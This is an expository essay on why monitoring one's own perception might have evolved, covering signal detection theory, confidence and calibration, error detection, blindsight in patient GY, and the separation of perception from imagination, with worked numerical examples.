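# The evolutionary functions of monitoring one's own perception

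## What does it mean to monitor one's own perception?

Perceptual monitoring, or perceptual metacognition, is the assessment of the reliability or source of one's own perceptual states. A person who glimpses something moving at the edge of a field can report what it looked like, and usually also how good a look they got. Psychologists have asked people for such confidence judgements for over a century, and more recently have looked for signs of the same ability in monkeys, rats and other animals. Researchers disagree about why it evolved. Animals survive by acting on the things around them, and it is not obvious what they gain by also representing their own perception. The main proposals are that monitoring keeps perception apart from imagination, that it supports planning over the long distances visible on land, that it controls when to look again or act, and that it lets individuals tell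 others how sure they are. A related question is whether artificial systems that perceive would need a similar ability.

### First-order and higher-order representations

A walker on a foggy night sees an upright shape on the road ahead, and some state of the walker's brain has the content "there is a person ahead". This is a first-order representation because it is about the world, and it is true or false depending on what is on the road. The walker may also think, or merely feel, that the view is too poor to rely on. That is a higher-order representation, an internal state about another internal state, and its truth depends on how well the walker's vision is tracking the road. The walker can be right to distrust the view even if a person is there, and can be confident of seeing a person when the shape is a signpost. In *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, Brown, Lau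 and LeDoux make the same distinction. They associate first-order visual representations with the visual areas of the cortex and higher-order ones mostly with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

Some thoughts that look like monitoring are actually first-order. "It is foggy tonight" is about the weather, even though it is a good reason to be cautious. An animal that slowed down just because it was foggy would behave much like one that doubted its own eyes, so monitoring is hard to demonstrate in creatures that cannot describe their states.

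Monitoring need not be deliberate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* distinguishes experience-based monitoring, in which a cue such as the ease of one's own response produces a feeling of likely success, from concept-based monitoring, which relies on beliefs about one's abilities. A walker who reasons "my eyes are bad at night" is using concept-based monitoring. Only the experience-based kind is plausible in most animals.

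### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of decisions like the walker's. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* also introduces it with the example of a foggy street. The observer combines all the evidence for a person, such as a faint outline or a sound like footsteps, into a single number that represents the strength of the evidence. That number varies even when the road stays the same, because the fog shifts, few photons reach the eye from a dim scene, and neurons respond differently to identical stimuli. Over many occasions, the values form two bell curves. The noise distribution describes the occasions when nobody is there, and the signal distribution, which has a higher average, describes the occasions when somebody is. Where the curves overlap, a given value could have come from either, so no decision rule can prevent every error.

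Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves in units of their common spread:

d′ = (mean of signal − mean of noise) / standard deviation

At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer can only guess. If a person is present half the time, an observer can be right at most about 69% of the time at d′ = 1 and about 84% at d′ = 2.

The criterion is the strength of evidence above which the observer reports that something is there. Lowering it produces more hits (correct reports of a person) and more false alarms, but doesn't change d′. The percentage of correct answers depends on both the criterion and d′, so it can't separate them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the theory compares two people who try to recognise faces from an earlier list. One accepts 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, and so scores 84% correct. The other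 accepts 98% of the old and 50% of the new, and scores 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second person is more willing to say "old".

The best place for the criterion depends on how common the signal is and on what the errors cost. If the noise curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Landy's derivation gives

c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ (P(noise)/P(signal)) × (V(noise)/V(signal)) ]

where each P is the probability of that state of the world and each V is how much better it is to be right than wrong in that state. When everything is even, the logarithm is zero and the criterion sits halfway between the curves. On a road where somebody is present one time in five, a walker with d′ = 1 should raise it from 0.5 to about 1.9, and will then detect only 19% of the people who are there, with false alarms on 3% of the empty occasions. If a miss is very costly, V(signal) grows and the criterion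 drops. A deer that bolts at most rustles may thus be following the best available rule with perfectly good ears. People, for their part, tend to move the criterion in the right direction but less far than the formula requires.

### Confidence, metacognitive sensitivity and calibration

Confidence is an observer's estimate of the probability that its own perceptual decision is correct. In the theory, the observer can base this estimate on how far the evidence falls from the criterion. Evidence close to the criterion could easily have come from either curve, whereas evidence far beyond it rarely comes from the wrong one. In the model Landy describes, the observer places two further cut-offs, one on each side of the criterion, and is "sure" only when the evidence lies outside them. Observers can also use the visible quality of the stimulus, how slowly they responded, and their recent success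 rate.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an observer's confidence separates correct decisions from errors. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from a count of how often high and low confidence accompany right and wrong decisions. Here is such a count for two imaginary observers, A and B, who both have d′ = 1 and are each right on 69 of 100 trials. A correct act earns 1 point, a wrong act loses 2, and abstaining earns nothing.

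| Observer | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Points if it always acts | Points if it acts only when sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 8 | 24 | 23 | 7 | 29 |
| B | 35 | 16 | 34 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The observers see equally well, and an experimenter who recorded only their decisions could not tell them apart. But A is right on 85% of its sure trials and B on 69%, which is no better than B's average over all trials. With these payoffs, acting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A is right on only 24 of its 47 unsure trials, so it gains 22 points by abstaining on them. B is right as often when unsure as when sure, so it loses 4 points by abstaining, and an animal that acts on an uninformative monitor like B's would do better without one.

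The usefulness of monitoring depends as much on the payoffs as on the monitor's accuracy. If a wrong act lost only half a point, A would score 53.5 by always acting and 41 by acting only when sure, so heeding its doubts would lower its score even though they are accurate. An evolutionary argument for monitoring therefore has to show that ancestral animals' errors did serious harm and that the animals could hold back instead of acting.

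A also does better than the strength of the evidence alone would allow. If an ideal observer with d′ = 1 used only that strength and was sure on 45 correct trials, it would also be sure on about 13 errors, whereas A is sure on only 8. The ideal observer's best possible score under the original payoffs is about 19 points. A must therefore be using other information, perhaps the visible quality of each stimulus.

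Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. An observer can be calibrated without metacognitive sensitivity. B could say "69%" on every trial and be right about itself on average while never picking out an error. An observer can also have metacognitive sensitivity without being calibrated. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who answers 60% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and who gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they are far too high. Under the payoffs above, she would act on every question, since even 80% exceeds two thirds, and would lose 20 points in 100 questions. If she had learned that she is always wrong when she reports 80% confidence,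 she could have skipped those questions and gained 60 points. In a separate review, Fleming points out that miscalibrated confidence can lead to failure even when ability is more than adequate.

Metacognitive sensitivity is harder to measure fairly than the table suggests, because it depends on how hard the task is. Someone who performs at chance cannot tell correct answers from errors, since the correct ones are lucky guesses. A common remedy, which Fleming and Lau recommend, is to calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the real d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was unavailable to the confidence judgements. A would score above 1 and B close to 0.

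In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of metacognition on six large sets of human data. In one test he deliberately corrupted the confidence ratings, lowering them on a few correct trials and raising them on a few errors. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. However, many still varied strongly with task performance, and most agreed poorly when the same people were tested in another session. A difference in score between two people, or between two species on different tasks, may therefore partly reflect the task or the day of testing.

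### What "function" means

An animal might benefit from having a monitor like A's even if the monitor did not evolve because of that benefit, so two senses of "function" need to be distinguished. In the historical sense, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, meaning that ancestors with the trait left more descendants because of that effect. In the other sense, its function is whatever it now contributes to the organism's life. Pumping blood is the heart's function in both senses. Parts of the human visual system now serve reading very well, but reading is their function only in the second sense. Writing is only about five thousand years old and most people's ancestors were illiterate until recently, so those parts almost certainly did not evolve for reading.

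A trait's function can also change over time. Some dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers, probably for warmth or display. Their descendants used feathers in flight, and selection then reshaped them for flying. Biologists call the reuse of an existing trait for a new purpose exaptation. Selection can keep refining a trait after its reuse, so one trait may have several functions in succession. This makes it harder to choose between accounts of why monitoring evolved. Monitoring could have arisen to control action and become useful in conversation much later. In that case, we could learn little about its origin from evidence that people now benefit from sharing how confident they are, and an ancient origin would not rule out later selection for communication.

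The best evidence that selection favoured monitoring would probably come from living species, because fossils preserve little evidence of behaviour and none of confidence. Skulls record the size of eyes and braincases, which helps to date changes in vision but cannot show whether an animal ever doubted what it saw. If monitoring had appeared independently in several living lineages that faced the same problem, and was absent or weak in close relatives that did not face it, that problem would be a good candidate for the cause. Only independent origins count as separate cases, so twenty species of monkey that inherited monitoring from one ancestor amount to a single case.

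The details of the trait can help too. A monitor that evolved to prompt a second look should work quickly, before the animal commits to an action, while one that evolved to inform others could work afterward, provided it took a form they could understand. Payoff calculations like the one for A and B can show that a benefit is possible and under what conditions, but not that those conditions held in the past. Researchers could also, in principle, test whether individuals that monitor better survive and breed more successfully, which would be evidence of selection today.

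It is easy to invent a plausible story about why monitoring is useful. In *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, Mazor complains that theoretical predictions about consciousness are often untestable, especially claims about experience in other beings. This is less of a problem for monitoring, because good monitoring changes what an animal does and when it abstains. It is more of a problem for claims about why monitoring evolved, which deserve belief to the extent that they predict a pattern that rival accounts do not.

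### Higher-order theories of consciousness

Interest in monitoring comes partly from higher-order theories of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, these theories all hold that a mental state is conscious when it is the object of a suitable higher-order representation. The motivation is that perception sometimes guides behaviour without awareness. A driver deep in conversation stays on the road and later remembers none of the driving, and patients with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, respond correctly to things they report not seeing. Higher-order theorists say that ordinary conscious perception differs because the subject is in some way aware of being in the perceptual state. They disagree about whether this awareness resembles perception or thought, and about whether the higher-order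 thought must actually occur or need only be ready to occur. First-order theorists reject this approach, and some hold that a perception is conscious if it is available to belief and reasoning, whether or not anything represents it.

Monitoring could have a function even if every higher-order theory is false. A's advantage over B comes from the errors it avoids, and would be the same whether or not either observer has any experience. Most higher-order theorists also don't identify consciousness with confidence. Brown and colleagues explain that people are typically aware of making a confidence judgement but usually unaware of the higher-order states that the theory posits. However, magnetic stimulation that disturbs prefrontal activity affects both conscious perception and explicit confidence judgements, which they take as a sign of shared machinery. They suggest that metacognition may have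 evolved first, for reasons unrelated to consciousness, and that the same mechanism later came to serve conscious experience, which would be another case of exaptation. Their suggestion is tentative, and shared machinery alone would not show which use came first.

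## What does a monitor add to perception?

An animal may not need a monitor, because perception can itself represent uncertainty. For example, a brain can represent a predator's location as a range of possible positions that is wider at night than in daylight. The animal can then be cautious at night without its brain representing anything about itself. Explaining why monitoring evolved therefore requires identifying something it does that this kind of uncertainty cannot.

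### Uncertainty without a monitor

Consider a person who both sees and touches the rim of a cup. Vision puts the rim 10 cm away, with noise whose standard deviation (σ) is 1 cm. Touch puts it at 12 cm, with a σ of 2 cm. The most accurate way to combine them gives each sense a weight proportional to 1/σ²:

weight of vision = (1/1²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 0.8, leaving 0.2 for touch

The combined estimate is 10.4 cm, with a σ of about 0.9 cm, which is lower than for either sense alone. A plain average would have a σ of about 1.1 cm, worse than vision alone. People and rodents both come close to the optimum when they combine senses, according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*.

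The brain could do this without calculating any weights. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) describes a probabilistic population code, in which the overall strength of a population's response carries the uncertainty. Each neuron has a preferred position, and the centre of the activity gives the estimate. A clear view produces more spikes than a dim one. Suppose the visual population fires 80 spikes centred on 10 cm and the touch population fires 20 centred on 12 cm. If a third population simply adds them up, it fires 100 spikes centred on 10.4 cm, which is the optimal estimate if the first two populations have equally broad tuning and their spikes vary independently. The whole process is about the cup, and nothing in it has the content "my eyes are better than my fingers".

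Some apparent evidence for monitoring may show only that first-order perceptual representations vary in uncertainty. Van Bergen and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how uncertain the visual cortex was about the tilt of a striped patch on each trial. When the estimated uncertainty was higher, people's judgements of the tilt were more variable and more biased, and the researchers concluded that people monitor their own uncertainty. Peters and Azimi Asrari dispute this conclusion because a more uncertain first-order representation would make judgements more variable whether or not anything monitored it, and the experiment did not separately measure how uncertain people thought they were.

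The same distinction applies to the sense of control. In one experiment, participants moved a hidden finger while watching a virtual hand, which lagged behind on one of two movements, and reported which movement they felt more in control of. Poor lighting made their vision noisier. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* found that this noise influenced their judgements without any need for metacognition.

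Perception can also remain intact when the monitor is impaired. *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* cites studies in which lesions or magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impaired people's confidence judgements but not their performance. Extra confidence doesn't seem to help much with remembering what one has seen, either. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* separated confidence from accuracy in healthy observers and found that confidence had no effect on working memory. For single decisions about a stimulus on a screen, then, the sceptic has a good case. But these tasks give a monitor little to do, since the experimenter keeps conditions steady and requires an answer on every trial.

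### Learning how noisy one's senses are

The spike count is a good guide to reliability only when whatever makes a sense unreliable also reduces its firing, as darkness does. Disease or injury might instead scatter the responses without changing their number.

Suppose the σ of vision in the cup example rises from 1 to 3 cm, but vision keeps its weight of 0.8. The σ of the combined estimate is now about 2.4 cm, which is worse than touch alone. With the correct new weights, about 0.3 for vision and 0.7 for touch, it would be under 1.7 cm. So a person who doesn't notice the change would make better estimates with their eyes shut, while one who notices it can still benefit from vision.

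The brain could correct the weight it gives each sense without a higher-order representation. If the hand keeps missing the cup, ordinary learning could gradually weaken the connections from vision, and a weakened connection doesn't obviously represent anything. An explicit estimate of vision's reliability would allow faster correction across more tasks. Someone who has registered that their sight is poor tonight can be more careful when reaching, walking and catching, without first failing at each. We don't know how often ancestral animals faced changes sudden enough for this to matter.

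Estimating one's own noise is difficult, because one glimpse says little about how much glimpses vary. Peters and Azimi Asrari propose that the brain combines a current estimate of the noise with an expectation learned from experience:

p(uncertainty | current estimate) ∝ p(current estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty)

The last term is the learned expectation. People draw on the result on the left when they report their confidence. Suppose a walker's visual noise is usually 1 and tonight's estimate is 3. If the current estimate is twice as variable as the expectation, the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, and the walker's final estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. This keeps the walker from overreacting to one odd glimpse, but the walker would take some time to notice a real, sudden loss of vision.

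There is little direct evidence for the learned expectation. *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance* (Azimi Asrari and Peters, 2025) uses data from people who learned to change their own brain activity in a scanner. A circle showed them how closely their activity matched a target pattern, but nobody told them what the target was. The hypothesis is that they learned how the noise in their own representations was distributed and worked to reduce it. An AI model trained to remove noise from the recorded activity captured some of the differences in how well individuals did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because earlier researchers explained the same kind of learning as trial and error with reward, and a model can fit people's performance without using the same method.

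### Detecting errors and comparing senses

People often realise they are making a mistake as they make it, and the brain's electrical activity shows a characteristic signal around the moment of the wrong response. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, ask what kind of system could detect its own errors in this way. In their basic task, an observer decides whether something is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1), then judges the probability that the choice was correct.

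In a first-order model, one internal sample determines both the choice and the confidence. The observer chooses whichever of two answers the sample favours, so the chosen answer always seems at least as likely as the other. Confidence therefore cannot fall below 50%, and the observer can never conclude that it has probably made a mistake.

In a postdecisional model, confidence also depends on evidence that arrives after the choice. If the new evidence strongly favors the other option, confidence in the choice drops below 50%. That drop is enough to detect an error, and it requires only a memory of the action and an updated view of the world.

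Fleming and Daw's second-order model goes further. One sample, X_act, drives the action, and a separate but correlated sample, X_conf, informs the confidence judgement. The observer treats its own action, a, as a further piece of evidence, much as one might judge the answer of a colleague who had a different view of the same scene:

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

Confidence is the resulting probability that d matches the action. To calculate it, the observer needs beliefs about how noisy each sample is and how strongly the samples are correlated.

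Suppose that both samples have a σ of 1 and, for simplicity, are independent, and that the observer has just chosen "right". If X_conf is 0, it favors neither direction, but confidence is still 84% because this observer chooses correctly 84% of the time. If X_conf is −1, confidence falls to about 42%, and if it is −2, to about 9%, so the observer should be fairly sure of having made an error. As the correlation approaches 1 and the two samples become equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order model, in which the monitor only copies the decision signal and so cannot detect the decision's mistakes.

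This also explains how confidence can be more accurate than the decision it concerns, as it was for observer A. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reports an extreme case. Among 450 people who judged whether stimuli followed a set of rules, some did no better than chance, yet their confidence still distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers used one part of each person's answers to identify the poor performers and the rest to test them, to avoid picking people who had merely been unlucky. Because the task involved learned rules, the study doesn't establish that the same thing happens in perception.

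If the observer's own action is evidence, people should judge their own accuracy better after acting than before. Fleming and Daw found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people decided whether a word on a screen solved an anagram they had studied. Confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when people gave them after deciding. These ratings were also lower overall, as the model predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, people who rated later may simply have had longer to think, which would also improve their ratings in a postdecisional model. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* also concludes that actions inform confidence, and it cites earlier work in which people's accuracy depended on different features of a stimulus than their metacognitive performance did.

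A monitor might also put different senses on a common scale, though this is a weaker argument for monitoring than error detection is. In Fleming and Daw's basic task, a sample of 1 warrants 88% confidence if it comes from a sense with a σ of 1, but only 62% if it comes from a sense with a σ of 2. An animal that has time to respond to either a sound or a shape, but not both, would therefore do badly if it went by the raw strength of the signals. But if each sense already delivers a probability about the world, such as an 88% chance of a hawk, the animal can compare the probabilities directly without monitoring its own perception. It needs a monitor only when the senses do not share such a format, or when one of them has become less reliable without any change in its signals.

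### When confidence and performance come apart

Confidence does not always reflect the uncertainty in perception faithfully. If it did, anything that made people less accurate would also make them less confident, but in 2012 Rahnev and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex can lower accuracy and raise confidence. *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* cites this result as evidence that confidence and accuracy can diverge.

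This makes sense if the stimulation adds noise and the observer fails to allow for it. Suppose that movement to the right produces samples with a mean of 1 and a σ of 1, that movement to the left produces samples with a mean of −1 and the same σ, and that the observer feels sure whenever a sample is more than 1.5 from zero. The observer is right 84% of the time and sure 31% of the time. If the noise doubles, accuracy falls to 69%, but extreme samples become more common, so the observer feels sure 51% of the time. An observer who knew about the extra noise and wanted the same level of certainty would require a sample more than 6 from zero and would feel sure on fewer than 1% of trials.

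In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) tested this idea without stimulating the brain. They designed a moving display to mimic the addition of unbiased noise to the motion areas of the visual cortex, and recordings from monkeys confirmed that it did. Both people and monkeys decided faster and were more confident when the display was noisier. This suggests that neither species fully corrected for the added noise, at least over the course of an experiment.

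Electrical stimulation of the same motion areas had a gentler effect. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes a study in which monkeys judged the direction of motion and could sometimes decline the test for a small, certain reward. Weak currents pushed their choices towards the direction that the stimulated neurons respond to most strongly, but did not make the monkeys less confident overall. The effect resembled a real change in the motion plus a little extra noise. If the monkeys had a monitor, it did not identify the artificial signal as unreliable.

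In ordinary vision, people also tend to be overconfident about what they see at the edge of the visual field. Peters and Azimi Asrari attribute such mismatches between confidence and accuracy to learned expectations of noise. In work they describe, Winter and Peters modelled an observer who expects a certain level of noise at each distance from the centre of vision. They found that simple errors in these expectations could explain why confidence departs from accuracy and how attention changes the gap. In an extreme case, an observer who assumed a noise level (σ) of 1 when it was really 2 would report 88% confidence when the correct figure was 62%.

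Confidence can differ even when accuracy is the same. *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals* compared clear but disorganised motion with noisy but coherent motion. Observers judged the direction of both equally well but were more confident about the clear motion. They seem to have used clarity as a cue to accuracy, which is generally sensible but misled them in this case.

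Peters, Ro and Lau (2016), in *Who's afraid of response bias?*, discuss a better-known and more contested experiment, in which Lau and Passingham briefly showed people a square or a diamond, then a second figure that partly masked it. People identified the shape equally often at two different delays between the figures, but they reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Critics replied that the short delay fuses the shape and the mask into a single object, so people may have been describing a different appearance rather than a weaker one. Peters and colleagues answer that later experiments with better-matched stimuli reproduced the effect, though they concede that it is small and that Lau's laboratory has moved on to other methods.

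### Blindsight

Perception and the monitoring of it separate most in blindsight. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight, and reports being blind on his right side. In a wagering experiment by Persaud and colleagues (2007), he decided whether a stimulus was present and then placed a high or low bet on his answer. He was correct 70% of the time but bet optimally only 48%. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, objects that a person who dislikes losing money may bet low even with intact insight. He adds that the best strategy under those payoffs was always to bet high, so even perfect betting would not have demonstrated insight.

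A second experiment by Persaud's group, in 2011, is harder to dismiss. Michel and Lau report in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that the researchers weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He bet high equally often on both, which makes a dislike of losses an unlikely explanation. But on the blind side his high bets were less closely related to whether he was right. GY apparently knew he was doing well overall but had much less idea which answers were correct, which puts him closer to observer B than to A.

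*A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition* (Ko and Lau, 2012) explains blindsight as a failure to keep track of one's own visual responses. Damage to the visual cortex weakens the responses, but the patient keeps using a criterion suited to the responses before the damage. The table gives illustrative numbers. Its last column is for a task in which a stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the observer picks the interval with the stronger response, so the criterion doesn't affect the choice.

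| Situation | Noise (mean, σ) | Signal (mean, σ) | Criterion | d′ | Signals reported | Correct in two-alternative task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 84% | 92% |
| Responses shrink, criterion stays | 0, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 9% | 92% |
| Responses shrink, criterion follows | 0, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 84% | 92% |
| Responses shrink, sensitivity falls, criterion stays | 0, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 76% |

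In the second row, the responses separate signal from noise as well as before, yet the patient denies seeing 91% of the signals. Moving the criterion to 0.3 would remove the deficit entirely. Real patients also lose sensitivity, so the last row is more realistic. The size of the shift in the second row is plausible, with the criterion 2.3 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves. Azzopardi and Cowey measured about 2 for GY when he had to answer yes or no, and about 0 when he had to choose between two intervals.

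If Ko and Lau are right, blindsight shows what happens when the learned expectation goes out of date, and keeping the criterion current would be one of a monitor's most useful functions. But GY lived with his injury for decades and took part in many experiments. An outdated criterion should have adjusted in that time, so their explanation also requires that updating failed. *Deflating inflation* criticizes Ko and Lau for assuming without argument that criteria and confidence ratings reveal what patients experience. That is a serious problem for a theory of consciousness but a smaller one here, since a misplaced criterion wastes information whatever the patient experiences.

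Phillips argues that GY does see consciously on his blind side, though poorly and strangely, and is very cautious about calling it seeing. When Stoerig and Barth asked GY to press a button if he *saw* a light, he hardly responded anywhere on that side. When they asked him to press if he was *aware* of something, he responded over large parts of it. A change of wording should not restore an experience that brain damage has abolished, but it could easily change what someone is willing to report. In another study, GY knew where the targets might appear. At two of those locations he picked the correct interval on 98% and 97% of trials but reported awareness on 65% and 62%. Phillips also considers his account simpler, because it needs only one visual signal and a cautious criterion.

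Michel and Lau reply that being aware of *something* cannot explain how GY tells one feature from another. He might have learned to notice his own eye movements, for example, which would tell him that something had appeared but not what it was. They cite a patient who reported awareness more than half the time on tasks performed at chance. They also deny that a criterion must reflect caution in reporting. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when none is present, and people don't then experience a faint elephant. Perception itself may therefore have a criterion that signals must exceed before a person experiences anything.

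The two sides also disagree about how to explain a finding on stationary stimuli. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, tested the patient GY with both stationary and moving targets. Phillips agrees with Michel and Lau that, for the stationary targets, GY's sensitivity (d′) was lower when he answered yes or no than when he chose between intervals, even after the standard correction for the difference between the tasks. A fixed criterion, however cautious, cannot produce this, because it leaves d′ unchanged. Phillips suggests that GY's criterion was unstable. If a criterion varies with a standard deviation equal to that of the noise, a true d′ of 2 will be measured as 1.4. Michel and Lau accept that this is possible but ask why it should happen only with stationary stimuli. They suggest that GY had no experience of those stimuli to anchor his criterion.

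Phillips's case that GY has some experience on his blind side is fairly strong, but it explains the 2011 bets less well. Caution alone would have produced fewer high bets on the blind side, and GY placed as many there as on the good side. Phillips does point out that poor metacognition can arise without any unconscious vision, for instance if information decays or picks up noise after the decision. That is a reasonable defence of his view of consciousness, but in making it he concedes that good perceptual information can fail to reach the judgement of confidence, so the judgement requires something more than perception. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips doubts that improved measurements alone will settle whether blindsight is conscious, because the two sides disagree about how criteria and sensitivity relate to experience.

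### The costs of a monitor

A monitor requires brain tissue and energy, and possibly time. One that uses further evidence after a decision may finish its assessment too late to stop the action. To catch errors, a monitor also needs information that is partly independent of the decision, which probably requires additional pathways.

A monitor does not have to be very good to be worth having if mistakes do a lot of harm. Under the earlier payoffs, where a right act gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, an observer whose monitor worked like A's on about one decision in six, and like B's on the rest, would do about as well as one who always acted. A monitor that worked more often would do better than always acting, but the gain would have to outweigh the resources needed to maintain it.

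Wrong beliefs about one's own noise are more damaging because they produce errors that all go in the same direction. Fleming and Daw simulated an observer whose actual noise stayed fixed while its beliefs about that noise varied. Modest mistakes in these beliefs caused systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. With the same payoffs, a person who feels 88% confident in a peripheral glimpse that deserves 62% will act on it and lose an average of about 0.13 points each time, when abstaining would have been better. Underconfidence leads people to abstain when acting would be better, and GY's near-total denial of stimuli that he could locate almost perfectly is an extreme example of underconfidence.

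A second monitor could check the first, but it would need its own estimate of noise, and so would a third. At some level the brain has to rely on an unchecked assumption. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, Michel reaches a similar conclusion about the discriminator, the mechanism Lau's theory proposes for telling signals that reflect the world from imagination and noise. The discriminator has to compare the current signal with the usual level of noise, and Michel finds it more plausible that the brain assumes this level than that it tracks it. Maintaining an assumption takes fewer resources than tracking, but the assumption fails when the noise changes, as it does when magnetic stimulation makes people less accurate and more confident.

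## Is monitoring for telling perception from imagination?

Dim light and injury make sensory signals less reliable by weakening them or adding noise. A strong, clear signal can also mislead if the brain produced it without input from the eyes. Selection might therefore have favoured a monitor that identified where each signal came from.

Sensory neurons fire for many reasons besides the presence of what they represent, and Michel gives three examples. Neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously, at rates as high as when a face is present. If someone memorises five objects and then spends ten seconds on something else, researchers can still read the objects' identities and locations from activity in visual areas during the delay. And an expected stimulus can activate its own representation before it appears. Imagination is a fourth example. *Distinct Top-down and Bottom-up Brain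 Connectivity During Visual Perception and Imagery* reports brain scans in which seeing and imagining both activated early visual areas, the ventral stream (which helps to identify objects) and parietal areas.

In all these cases it would be a mistake to believe that the thing is there, so similar signals must sometimes have different effects on belief and action. In *Perceptual reality monitoring*, Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022) point out that people make mistakes about the source of a signal. Someone who hallucinates takes an internal signal for an external one. In the opposite error, the Perky effect, someone takes a real stimulus for something they imagined.

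### From memory to perception

Psychologists first studied this problem in memory. In 1981, Johnson and Raye proposed a framework for reality monitoring, the process of deciding whether a remembered event happened or was only imagined. On their account, people infer a memory's source from its qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them.

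Dijkstra and colleagues describe an experiment from the same year that tested how mental effort affects people's memory of where a word came from. Participants produced some words themselves and received others from the experimenter, and later had to say which were which. They were more likely to attribute their own word to the experimenter if it had been easy to produce, for example because the experimenter had supplied its first letter.

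A related problem arises even without imagination. When an animal turns its head, the image on its retina shifts much as it would if the world had moved. *The liabilities of mobility* (Merker, 2005) argues that moving animals must separate the sensory changes they cause from changes in the world, and that this need favoured the evolution of consciousness. But a brain can do much of this by subtraction, without judging how reliable its vision is. It can use a copy of the motor command to predict how far the image will shift. If it predicts 10 degrees and the image shifts by 12, the other 2 degrees are due to something outside the animal.

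Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory applies the question to present perception. It proposes a discriminator between perception and belief that can keep imagined or spurious signals from producing beliefs about the world. Lau also uses the theory to explain consciousness, which is a separate claim.

### How the discriminator would work

Some sensory signals never reach the discriminator. They may be too weak or too brief, or there may be no pathway to carry them there. Michel notes, for example, that the discriminator receives no direct input from the retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. The signals that do reach it may come from the outside world, from noise, or from "top-down" activity such as imagery and expectation.

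Michel suggests that the most important cue is the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how far current activity departs from the usual level of noise. The raw amount of activity is a poor guide because it depends on the state of the sensory system as well as on the stimulus. The ratio helps distinguish perception from noise, and also from imagery, because imagined signals are usually weaker and less precise.

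Dijkstra and colleagues trace this weakness to the direction the signals travel. Signals from the eye enter the primary visual cortex through its middle layers and move up to areas that represent whole objects and scenes, along connections that strongly drive neurons to fire. Imagery starts in the higher areas and travels back down, along connections that mostly adjust ongoing firing. Neurons in the higher areas respond to large regions of the visual field, so the images they send down are also coarse.

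Voluntary control is another cue. A person choosing a sofa can imagine it in green and then in red, but cannot change the colour of the one in the shop. The brain scans mentioned above also showed a large increase in activity in the inferior frontal gyrus during imagery, and Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could use the strength of such top-down control. But control is an imperfect guide, because people partly control what they see by choosing where to look, and unwanted images can appear without seeming real.

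High predictability can be a sign of either imagination or perception. Someone who deliberately imagines an elephant can predict its appearance better than that of the next animal to come round a corner. But perception usually fits a person's model of the world better than imagery does, and eye movements change what the person sees in predictable ways. Michel adds that involuntary images are usually less predictable than perception. To use predictability as a cue, the discriminator would need to take into account what kind of prediction had failed.

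Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that no cue settles the source by itself, which makes combining them worthwhile. Suppose that perception and imagery are equally common and that their strengths differ by a d′ of 2. A criterion halfway between them misclassifies 16% of signals. If voluntary control provides an independent cue with a d′ of 1.5, the best combination of the two has

d′ = √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5

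and misclassifies about 11%. The second cue helps less if it tends to fail on the same occasions as the first.

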